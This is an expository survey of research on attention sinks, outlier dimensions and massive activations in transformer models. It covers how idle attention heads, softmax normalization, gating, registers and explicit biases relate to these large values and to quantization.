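Kurtosis also rose with size in the unmodified GPT-2 models. Kaul and colleagues expected this from analyzing a simplified vector with one outlier and Gaussian values elsewhere. If the outlier's magnitude equals the width $d$, the kurtosis is about $d$, but if the magnitude stays fixed, the kurtosis falls back toward 3 as the width increases. The next table compares their measurements with each model's width, which is roughly the maximum possible kurtosis.

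| Parameters | Width | Kurtosis, first token | Share of width | Kurtosis, other tokens | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 512 | 313.8 | 61% | 77.9 | 15% |
| 130M | 768 | 514.9 | 67% | 141.5 | 18% |
| 350M | 1,024 | 820.3 | 80% | 161.8 | 16% |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 1,656.5 | 81% | 351.9 | 17% |

As the models get larger, the kurtosis at ordinary tokens more than quadruples, but it barely changes as a share of the model's width. The larger models in this set are therefore not clearly more dominated by their outlier dimensions. The first token's vector, however, does become more concentrated with size.

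With both changes, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a kurtosis of about 3 at all tokens and a perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the unmodified model. Its largest first-token value fell from about 56,800 to 182. Spreading the original vector evenly over its 2,048 coordinates would still have left about 1,255 in each, so the changes also shrank the vector. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the modified model's perplexity to only 13.6, but raised the unmodified model's to about 3,578.

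Switching optimizers later may not undo the effect. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) used Muon to fine-tune an image model already trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and the outliers hardly shrank. This makes sense because Muon treats all bases alike, so it should not tend to remove an alignment with the axes any more than to create one. However, the measurements come from inside feed-forward blocks, where the coordinates have a special role under any optimizer.

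### Do the coordinates carry meaning?

Inside a feed-forward block, a nonlinear function acts separately on each coordinate, or neuron, of the expanded vector. Rotating the vector before that function changes the result, so the architecture privileges the neuron basis. Recent work finds these neurons fairly easy to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of them in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

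In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that networks that solve the same hard task should come to share individual units where a nonlinearity acts on each unit. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, and they prove that the argument does not extend to its coordinates, because a change of basis can mix all of them without changing the network's function. Two models could therefore represent the same information with no matching coordinates.

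de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether coordinates match in practice. They compared 12 models from six families, the largest with 3 billion parameters. For each coordinate of one model, they found the best-correlated coordinate of another on a training set of sentences, then measured the correlation of each pair on new sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's vectors, which preserves all distances but mixes the axes.

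With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The gap of 0.021 is small but appeared in all 12 comparisons, including one with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. Matching coordinates to brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and to linguistic features such as grammatical correctness, produced similar gaps.

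A rotation optimized for the best match beat the original axes for every model and every target. On the grammar tests, the best rotation reached a correlation of about 0.78, while the original axes improved on random ones by only 0.018. One rotation worked almost equally well for all 16 linguistic tests, so the advantage did not come from choosing new axes for each test. The original axes carry some meaning of their own, but most of the information lies along other directions.

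This preference for the original axes develops during training. In five sizes of Pythia, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after about 60 billion tokens. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may cause the gap by scaling each weight separately, including the weights through which neurons write to the residual stream. A coordinate that receives most of its input from a few neurons could then take on their meaning. They did not test this explanation. The gap also appeared in Mamba models, which have no attention heads, so attention can't be the only source.

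A few outlier dimensions might account for some of the gap. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token and any final punctuation mark because those vectors were often orders of magnitude longer than the rest and inflated the results. Excluding them removes most massive activations, but outlier dimensions are large at ordinary tokens too. They also standardized every coordinate, which removes the outlier dimensions' size advantage if done before the rotation.

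Outliers can contribute only a little as targets, because every target coordinate counts equally in the average. If 6 of Pythia-160M's 768 coordinates were outliers, and their correlations rose from 0.25 to 1, the average would rise by only 0.006, less than a third of the gap. This limit does not apply to outliers as matches, because one coordinate may be the best match for many targets. An outlier dimension that tracks word frequency, as some do, could plausibly be such a match. Repeating the comparison without the outlier dimensions would show how much they matter, but de Varda and colleagues did not report such a test. They also did not include a model as large as Qwen3-8B, where a single coordinate holds nearly all the variance.

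## 2023: attention sinks and heads that need to do nothing

Adam may explain why large values line up with single coordinates, but not why the first token's values are so much larger than the rest or why that token draws so much attention. Several studies from 2023 onward trace both sinks and outliers to the requirement that a head's attention weights sum to one.

### A head with nothing to add

Many attention heads are useful only in specific contexts. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. At other positions its output isn't useful, but softmax still makes its attention weights sum to one. The head then attends to the marker at the start of the text, which has the shortest value vector, so it adds very little to the residual stream.

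The table shows a made-up example of such a head, with four tokens and two-dimensional value vectors. The last column shows the attention weights after the first token is removed.

| Token | Value vector | Weights with a sink | Equal weights | First token removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.02, −0.01) | 0.95 | 0.25 | none |
| Second | (2, 1) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Third | (−1, 3) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
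| Fourth | (1, −2) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| **Head's output** | | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.60, 1.20) |

With 95% of its attention on the first token, the head outputs a vector of length 0.07. Equal attention would produce one ten times as long. In general, if $s$ is the sink and $\bar o_t$ is what the head would output at token $t$ without it, then

$$o_t = A_{ts}\,v_s + (1-A_{ts})\,\bar o_t .$$

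When $v_s$ is close to zero, only the second term matters, and the sink scales the head's output by $1-A_{ts}$, here 0.05. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) calls this factor an implicit gate.

The required gap between scores grows with the length of the text. With 2,048 tokens, the sink must score about 10.6 higher than each of the others to get 95% of the attention.

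### When the first tokens leave the cache

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. An obvious way to limit this cache, which grows with the text, is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues, who named attention sinks, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60, so their position matters much more than their meaning.

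In the invented head, removing the first token makes each remaining attention weight 20 times as large and increases the length of the output from 0.07 to 1.34. The head should add almost nothing, but it now adds a large, irrelevant vector.

Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of initial tokens they kept. The table gives perplexity on 100 books, with a total cache size of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

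| Model | None kept | One kept | Two kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" recommends keeping the first four tokens in the cache, although only Llama-2-7B, of the pretrained models it tests, benefits from more than one. The paper suggests that models spread their sinks over several tokens when training texts don't all begin with the same one. To test this, it compares three models with 160 million parameters. The first was trained with a learnable extra token at the start of every text, and it reached a perplexity of 18.01 with only that token and recent ones in the cache. The second, an ordinary model, reached 18.49 with one initial token and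 18.05 with two. The third used softmax-1, which should remove the need for a sink, but its perplexity still fell from 19.90 with one initial token to 18.01 with four.

Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones. It stayed stable over texts of 4 million tokens and ran up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the window for each new token. The model cannot recall anything that has left the window. Su and colleagues add that sinks can appear later in a text, where a rule that protects only the first positions would miss them.

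### How idle heads could produce outliers

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, returned to their 2021 idea that attending to the separator is a harmless default. They recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean in the feed-forward outputs of BERT-base's layers 10 and 11. More than 97% of these values occurred at separators, full stops and commas. All of them fell in seven hidden dimensions, including 308 and 381, the two that Kovaleva and colleagues had found.

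In the heads they examined, nearly all attention often went to these same tokens, whose value vectors were small. They proposed that idle heads cause the outliers in four steps:

1. Some heads learn to leave a token's vector unchanged by attending to common, uninformative tokens with small value vectors.
2. This requires a wide gap between scores, because the weights on all other tokens must be close to zero. Softmax would need an infinite gap to reach exactly zero.
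3. LayerNorm shrinks large values on their way to the head, so the previous feed-forward block must produce very large ones to create the gap.
4. Since the weights never reach zero, the gradient keeps pushing the gap wider, and the outliers grow as training continues.

The attention patterns support the first step, and the second follows from the softmax formula. The last two steps are less certain. Normalization limits how large a coordinate can get, so once a value dominates its vector, increasing it further hardly changes what the head receives. The pressure in step 4 should therefore weaken. The hypothesis also applies best to the few tokens that serve as sinks. In the GPT-2 models of Kaul and colleagues, softmax-1 reduced the first token's kurtosis but left the outlier dimensions at other tokens almost unchanged.

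### Clipped softmax and gated attention

If the hypothesis is right, a head that has an easier way to do nothing should not need outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two such changes and trained models from scratch with each. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(z)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \zeta\ge 1,\quad \gamma\le 0.$$

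With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.03$, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly 0. A head can then do nothing by spreading its attention evenly over 100 tokens, since each weight of 0.01 becomes 0. Clipped weights also have zero gradient, so training on them doesn't widen the gap between the softmax inputs.

In BERT-base, these settings reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20 and the perplexity after W8A8 rounding from 1,294 to 4.55. Setting $\zeta$ to 1.03 and $\gamma$ to 0, which allows exact ones but not exact zeros, did not help. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because only the zeros let a head do nothing.

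Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(G(x))\odot\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)V, \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

$G$ is a small learned function that computes one gate per head and token. A gate of 0.05 reduces a head's output as much as the sink does in the invented example, but without a large score. In BERT-base, the simplest version adds 780 parameters to each layer.

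The table shows the results for OPT-125M. Some versions also apply weight decay to LayerNorm's gains, which OPT does not normally do.

| Attention | Weight decay on gains | Perplexity, 16-bit | Largest value | Kurtosis | Perplexity, W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 15.84 | 340 | 1,777 | 21.18 |
| Gated | no | 15.61 | 36 | 42 | 16.41 |
| Ordinary | yes | 15.96 | 88 | 2,080 | 39.46 |
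| Gated | yes | 15.55 | 9 | 19 | 16.02 |
| Clipped softmax | yes | 16.29 | 63 | 19,727 | 37.22 |

Gating removed most of the outliers and slightly improved the unrounded model. Clipped softmax, which had worked well in BERT, raised the kurtosis about tenfold and barely improved the rounded model. Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain this. Their kurtosis is computed over many tokens at once, so it can exceed the model's width of 768 and is not comparable with the per-token figures of Kaul and colleagues.

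Gating was a less complete fix in larger models. With 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), it lowered perplexity from 37.5 to 14.4 at 350 million parameters and from 990 to 30 at 1.3 billion. The larger gated model had a perplexity of 12.2 before rounding, so rounding still more than doubled it. Developers have since used gates in much larger models.

The accuracy gain in a small vision transformer is weaker evidence for gating than its size suggests, because the gated model also had an extra LayerNorm right after the image enters the network. Accuracy after rounding rose from 69.2% to 79.8% with both changes, and adding the LayerNorm alone to the ordinary model gave 79.6%.

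### Registers in vision transformers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in DINOv2, an image model from Meta that treats each small patch of a picture as a token. In its largest version, most patches have an output vector with a length below 100, but 2.37% have one with a length above 150. These long vectors usually belong to background patches that look like their neighbours. They become distinct around layer 15 of 40, and appear only after a third of training.

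Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 model sizes have outlier tokens, which resembles the size threshold that Dettmers and colleagues reported for language models. But two other vision transformers, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, have them at a size where DINOv2 does not, so the training method also matters.

Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors. The classifiers located an ordinary patch within the image 41.7% of the time and a high-norm patch only 22.8% of the time. Classifiers trained to name the type of aircraft in the picture were right 17.1% of the time from an ordinary patch and 79.1% of the time from a high-norm one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

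To give the model somewhere else to store this information, they added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the output. Training with registers removed the high-norm patches from all three kinds of model. One register was enough for DINOv2, though the team used four. With registers, DINOv2's score on a test of finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4, while OpenCLIP's fell from 38.8 to 37.1. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) mimics the effect without retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the high-norm tokens.

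Bondarenko and colleagues found small value vectors at the outlier patches of their vision transformer, which suggests that those patches contribute little. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that one model can contain both kinds of sink. In the largest version of DINOv2, many sinks in the early and middle layers have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as the do-nothing account predicts. Deeper layers contain broadcast sinks, which have value vectors of ordinary length and add nearly the same vector to every token.

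Setting the value vectors of do-nothing sinks to zero barely changed the model's final patch vectors, while replacing them with ordinary value vectors changed the patch vectors much more. Removing the contribution of broadcast sinks also had a clear effect, so a bright column in an attention map is not enough to show that a head is idle. Registers take over both roles, so they move the sinks without eliminating them. Gating removes the do-nothing sinks but increases the number of broadcast sinks.

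### When sinks appear

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured sinks as the share of heads in which the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. The share was 99% in Llama-3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL. Even Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, had sinks, so language models can develop them with far fewer than 6.7 billion parameters. Pythia was the only family in which larger models tended to have more sinks.

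Gu and colleagues then trained many models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. In the standard run, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. Sinks did not appear when the training data was too limited, but they appeared with every position encoding the team tried, with no position encoding, and with both pre-norm and post-norm.

The content of the text hardly matters either. When the team fed Llama-3-8B random tokens, 91% of heads still had a sink, but when they repeated a single token, none did. Every position then has the same vector, including the massive activations normally found at the first token, so no position stands out.

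In the most direct test of the do-nothing account, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. About 73% of heads used this key as their sink, the first token stopped being a sink, and the loss barely changed. They then tried longer fixed value vectors. With a length of 20 along one coordinate, only 1.5% of heads used the extra key as a sink, while 26% used the first token. Heads were thus more likely to use the extra key as a sink when it added little to their output.

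They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which weighs each token separately, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. The share of heads with sinks fell from 18.2% to 0.4%. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they added up to one, raised it to 30.2%. In models with 1 billion parameters, the unnormalized sigmoid reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, and the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. The massive activations also disappeared.

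*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this result for an artificial task. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero at every other position. As the error of a one-layer softmax model approaches zero, its attention to the first token must approach 100% at every position except the trigger. Attention that uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, can solve the task perfectly without a sink. For deeper softmax models, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and position, so it can't explain why sinks are so common in real models.

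### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues explain sinks as a way to limit how much attention mixes tokens. Attention averages information from different tokens, and if this happens in too many layers, the tokens' vectors become hard to tell apart. Suppose, as a simplification, that each layer moves every token's vector 10% of the way toward the average. After 32 layers, 3% of the original differences remain. If sinks reduce the movement to 0.5% per layer, 85% remain.

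Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$'s starting vector alters token $j$'s final vector, and prove the bound

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{(\ell)} .$$

Each path runs from $i$ to $j$ through the $L$ layers. The term $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the attention along one step of the path, summed over heads and adjusted for the residual connection, and $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Attention that goes to a sink is unavailable to the other paths, which lowers the bound. More layers and longer texts add paths, so Barbero and colleagues predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

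Both predictions held. Among models with 120 million parameters trained on the same number of tokens, those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. Their losses were similar. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. These three models also differ in depth and number of heads, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

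A test on Gemma 7B is harder to interpret. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' vectors changed much more without the opening marker than with it. But removing the marker may disrupt the model in other ways. In one of their own models, trained with a marker always in first position, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

The two accounts are largely compatible. An idle head mixes nothing, and Barbero and colleagues describe the apostrophe head as an approximate "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. The accounts differ on whether a sink's value vector must be close to zero. To prevent mixing, a head only has to ignore the other tokens, so a sink with a large but constant value vector would work as well as one with a value of zero. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, however, heads stopped attending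 to the extra key as its constant value grew, which favours the do-nothing account. The effect of text length favours the over-mixing account. If value vectors pointed in random directions, their average would shrink as the text grew longer, so an idle head would have less need for a sink.

Tokens would also stop mixing if each attended only to itself. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026), Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues report that this pattern is common in trained models, though less common than sinks. They also found that, as the over-mixing account assumes, spreading attention more evenly made tokens more alike in most heads of the models they measured.

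To explain why sinks are more common, they prove that in a wide range of settings a model can produce a sink with smaller weights than self-attention of this kind requires. Weight decay should therefore favour sinks. Experiments by Gu and colleagues partly support this. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with sinks from 15% to 41%, but the 15% without weight decay must have another cause.

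## 2024: massive activations, constant values that act as biases

Research on attention sinks had shown which tokens attention heads attend to when idle, but not how those tokens differ from others inside the model. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that these tokens carry massive activations whose values barely change from text to text. They argued that the activations act as biases, constants that a model adds regardless of its input.

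### Four values among 40,000

In Llama-2-7B, the hidden state for a short sentence contains about 40,000 numbers, at most four of which are massive. The table gives the five largest magnitudes in one hidden state from each of three models.

| Model | Five largest magnitudes | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 51; 47 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 |

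In Llama-2-70B, magnitudes can exceed 15,000.

The four massive activations in Llama-2-7B always lie in hidden dimensions 1415 and 2533. Two occur at the first token and two at the first full stop or line break, so a text without a full stop or line break has only two. Fine-tuning a model for chat leaves most of the values and positions unchanged. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations in dimension 2070, which led Sun and colleagues to suspect that Mixtral's developers had started from Mistral-7B.

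To see how the values change with depth, the team ran 100 texts of 4,096 tokens through each model. In Llama-2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and then shrink. In Llama-2-13B, they appear after layer 4. In each model, a single layer produces them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the trigger to one coordinate of a feed-forward block's input.

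Models differ in which tokens carry the values. Sun and colleagues sorted them into three classes.

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | Llama-2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and first full stop or line break | Llama-2-7B and its chat version |
| First token, punctuation, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of" | Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

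Even the smallest GPT-2, with just over 100 million parameters, has massive activations, so they appear far below the supposed threshold of 6.7 billion.

Sun and colleagues suggested reasons for these locations but did not test them. The first token is the only one that every other token can attend to, which makes it a convenient place for a constant. Full stops and words like "of" carry little meaning, so overwriting their vectors loses little information. The delay of a few layers would allow attention to copy any meaning the tokens have to other positions before their vectors are overwritten.

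### How they differ from outlier dimensions

To check whether massive activations lie in outlier dimensions, Sun and colleagues applied the rule from *LLM.int8()* to 100 texts and counted a dimension as an outlier if it met the rule in more than 90 of them. They found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B. None of these dimensions had massive activations.

The rule makes this result likely. It requires values of at least 6 at 6% of token positions, which is about 246 tokens in a text of 4,096. Massive activations in Llama-2-7B occur at two tokens at most, or 0.05%, so they can't qualify a dimension on their own, however large they are. The result does show that ordinary tokens rarely reach 6 in dimensions 1415 and 2533. In a text of 16 tokens, the first token would make up 6.25% of positions and could meet this part of the rule alone.

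Where activations are measured also matters, because Dettmers and colleagues mostly measured normalized values. In the raw stream, the two massive activations on the first token of Llama-2-7B average about 2,557 and −1,507. RMSNorm without its gain reduces them to about 55 and −32, the size of the ordinary outlier values in the 13-billion-parameter fairseq model. After this normalization, the two phenomena differ only in how many tokens they affect.

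Normalization can instead enlarge the values of ordinary tokens. If a token's vector has a root mean square of 0.5, normalization doubles every coordinate, so a raw value of 3 becomes 6 and reaches the threshold. The counts of 10 and 25 might therefore have been different if taken where Dettmers and colleagues measured.

In some models the two phenomena share dimensions. Kaul and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium the same few dimensions are unusually large at all positions and most extreme at the first token. The overlap in Llama-2-13B is less direct. Dimension 2100 is one of the two with massive activations, and earlier researchers had found that setting its normalization gain to zero ruined the model's performance. By contrast, an image model trained by masked autoencoding has a dimension, 927, that is large at every token, but Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in it.

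Later papers often treat massive activations and outlier dimensions as one discovery. Sun, Canziani and colleagues credit Dettmers and colleagues with first identifying massive activations in large language models. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, begin the history with the rogue dimensions of 2021. The earlier studies recorded some very large values, but they described columns, so their findings don't automatically apply to single cells. The 2022 data on model size cover only dimensions that were large at many tokens, so they can't show at what size massive activations appear.

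Outlier dimensions and massive activations also seem to affect a model's predictions in different ways. Macocco and colleagues argue that outlier dimensions act directly, by favouring common words, while massive activations act indirectly, through attention. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, however, the outlier dimensions contribute almost nothing to the scores of the words they should favour, and Macocco and colleagues suspect that these dimensions may have a role closer to that of massive activations.

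### Setting the values to zero or to their means

To test whether Llama models depend on these values, Sun and colleagues changed them only in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation continue as usual. They either set the massive activations to zero or replaced each with its average over 100 texts. The table shows perplexity on WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles) and mean accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

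| Intervention | Perplexity, Llama-2-7B | Accuracy, Llama-2-7B | Perplexity, Llama-2-13B | Accuracy, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four massive activations in Llama-2-7B reduced its accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, which is about 40% on the tests used. As a control, zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

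In a linear layer $y = Wx + b$, training sets the bias $b$, which is then the same for every input. The two interventions suggest that massive activations act similarly. If they carried information about the text, averaging them would erase it and make the predictions worse. Averaging had no effect, while zeroing did enormous damage, so the model must depend on the values being present but not on how they vary.

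However, replacing the massive activations with their means could be harmless even if they varied a good deal, as long as the ratio between them stayed the same. This is because later blocks receive only a normalized copy of the stream. If both massive activations on a token grew by half, the root mean square would also grow by half, and RMSNorm would still output about 55 and −32.

Direct measurements are better evidence that the values are constant. Over 100 texts, the largest value in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean. In Llama-2-13B, the standard deviation was 1.1% of the mean. At positions with more ordinary magnitudes, the standard deviation was often at least as large as the mean.

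Shi and colleagues found the same stability in Qwen3-4B. After the layer that creates the massive activations, the first token's whole vector keeps nearly the same length through the middle layers and points in nearly the same direction for inputs from different tasks. Qwen3-4B does not add a special marker at the start of a text, so the first token can be any word and its embedding varies. The model's layers must therefore produce the nearly constant vector.

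### From a constant value to a bias in attention

Sun and colleagues followed the constant values through an attention block of Llama-2-7B:

1. Normalization leaves the spike token with two large coordinates and shrinks the others almost to zero.
2. The key and value matrices then act on little more than those two coordinates. Write $W_V^{(k)}$ for row $k$ of the value matrix, and leave out the gain. The value vector of spike token $s$ is
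$$v_s \approx 55\,W_V^{(1415)} - 32\,W_V^{(2533)},$$
which contains nothing that depends on the text. The key is constant for the same reason.
3. Many of the scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while scores against the spike token's key are slightly positive. Softmax therefore gives the spike token most of the attention. This pattern starts in layer 3, right after the massive activations appear.
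4. Each head adds the spike token's value vector, weighted by its share of attention, to the output for every later token.

If $C$ is the set of spike tokens, the head's output at token $t$ splits into two parts:

$$o_t = \sum_{s\in C} A_{ts}v_s \;+\; \sum_{s\notin C} A_{ts}v_s .$$

For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", $C$ contains "Summer" and the first full stop. Sun and colleagues plotted the first sum and found it nearly identical at every token. It also looked much the same for four other short texts, in each of the three layers they compared. They concluded that the model has learned a bias in its attention output, although the Llama architecture doesn't include one.

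Sun, Canziani and colleagues later found evidence for the step this depends on. In Llama-2-7B, the vectors of different spike tokens vary before the massive activations appear, but afterwards their cosine similarity is close to 1.

A constant value vector can still produce a varying bias, because the attention share $A_{ts}$ can change. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that in Llama-2-7B the share going to such tokens ranges from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens. These tokens also had small value vectors, as the do-nothing account of sinks predicts, so their main effect is on the second sum. The other tokens get 80% of the attention when the share is 20%, but only 5% when it is 95%. The paper therefore describes the outliers as a context-dependent scaling factor rather than a fixed bias.

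### Giving the model an explicit bias

If models develop massive activations because they need a bias in attention, supplying one should make the activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving every head one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$, both learned in training and attached to no token:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\;k']}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}.$$

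They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on about 2 billion tokens. With the extra keys and values, massive activations disappeared, and most of the attention went to the extra key, even in the first layer. This model, an ordinary GPT-2, and a GPT-2 with a learned sink token at the start of each text all scored 3.04 on held-out text. The paper calls this perplexity, but 3.04 is far too low a perplexity for a model of this size, so it is almost certainly the loss.

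Sun and colleagues also tried three other changes to attention, and An and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models. The table combines both sets of results.

| Change to attention | Outliers gone? | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | both teams |
| Learned sink token at the start of the text | no | Sun and colleagues |
| Extra learned key and value in each head | yes | both teams |
| Extra key and value fixed at zero (softmax-1) | no | Sun and colleagues |
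| Extra learned coordinate in the queries and keys | no | Sun and colleagues |
| Learned constant added to the head's output | no | both teams |
| Learned constant, weighted by context, added to the head's output | no | An and colleagues |
| Head's output multiplied by a factor that depends on context | yes | An and colleagues |

A plain constant is the most literal version of a fixed bias, and it failed in both studies. An and colleagues' comparison suggests why. Let $p$ be the share of attention that the extra key receives, and $\bar o$ the output the head would have without it. The successful version outputs

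$$p\,v' + (1-p)\,\bar o,$$

which adds a constant vector and also turns down everything else. When they trained a model with $p\,v' + \bar o$, which keeps the added vector but doesn't turn anything down, the outliers remained. A model that could only turn its heads up or down had none. The ability to reduce a head's output therefore seems to matter more than the vector the head adds.

Softmax-1 is hard to fit into this account. It also lets a head reduce its output, and in Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 models it cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%. Yet massive activations remained when Sun and colleagues tested it. This may be because softmax-1's extra key always scores zero, so a head can switch off only by pushing all its other scores well below zero. That may be harder than learning a key that scores highly when the head should be off. Neither team tested this explanation.

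### The same tests on 18 models

Sun and colleagues performed the language-model interventions only on Llama-2-7B and 13B, and tested explicit biases only on GPT-2. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the interventions on 18 models and found massive activations in all except OLMo-2 7B. They ran each model with and without the usual start-of-text marker, which Sun and colleagues had mostly left out. The table shows WikiText perplexity with the marker for 12 of the models.

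| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
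| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Massive activations are thus indispensable in some models but not all. In eight of the 17 models, zeroing them raised this perplexity by no more than about 11%. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since within the Gemma 3 family, zeroing them barely affects the models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters but multiplies the perplexity of the 4-billion-parameter model by 25.

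Replacing the values with their means was almost harmless in every model when the opening marker was present. Without the marker, it raised Gemma-3-12B's perplexity on web text from 24.9 to 26.8. Where setting the values to zero is also harmless, the mean test gives little evidence about whether they act as biases.

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail, but they noticed a weak pattern. The damage tends to be worst when massive activations appear abruptly, stay level and vanish abruptly, as in Llama-2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B, which was hardly affected, the massive activations grow in several steps through the middle layers.

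The design of the test may explain part of this pattern. Owen and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, zeroed the values once, at the layer where they first appear. If later layers keep adding to the same coordinates, they can rebuild what was removed. BERT's outlier dimensions had likewise seemed unimportant when Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed them in a single layer. The values build up gradually in Falcon-2-11B, Phi-2 and OPT, so a small effect in these models doesn't prove that the values have no function. Removing them at every layer would be a stronger test.

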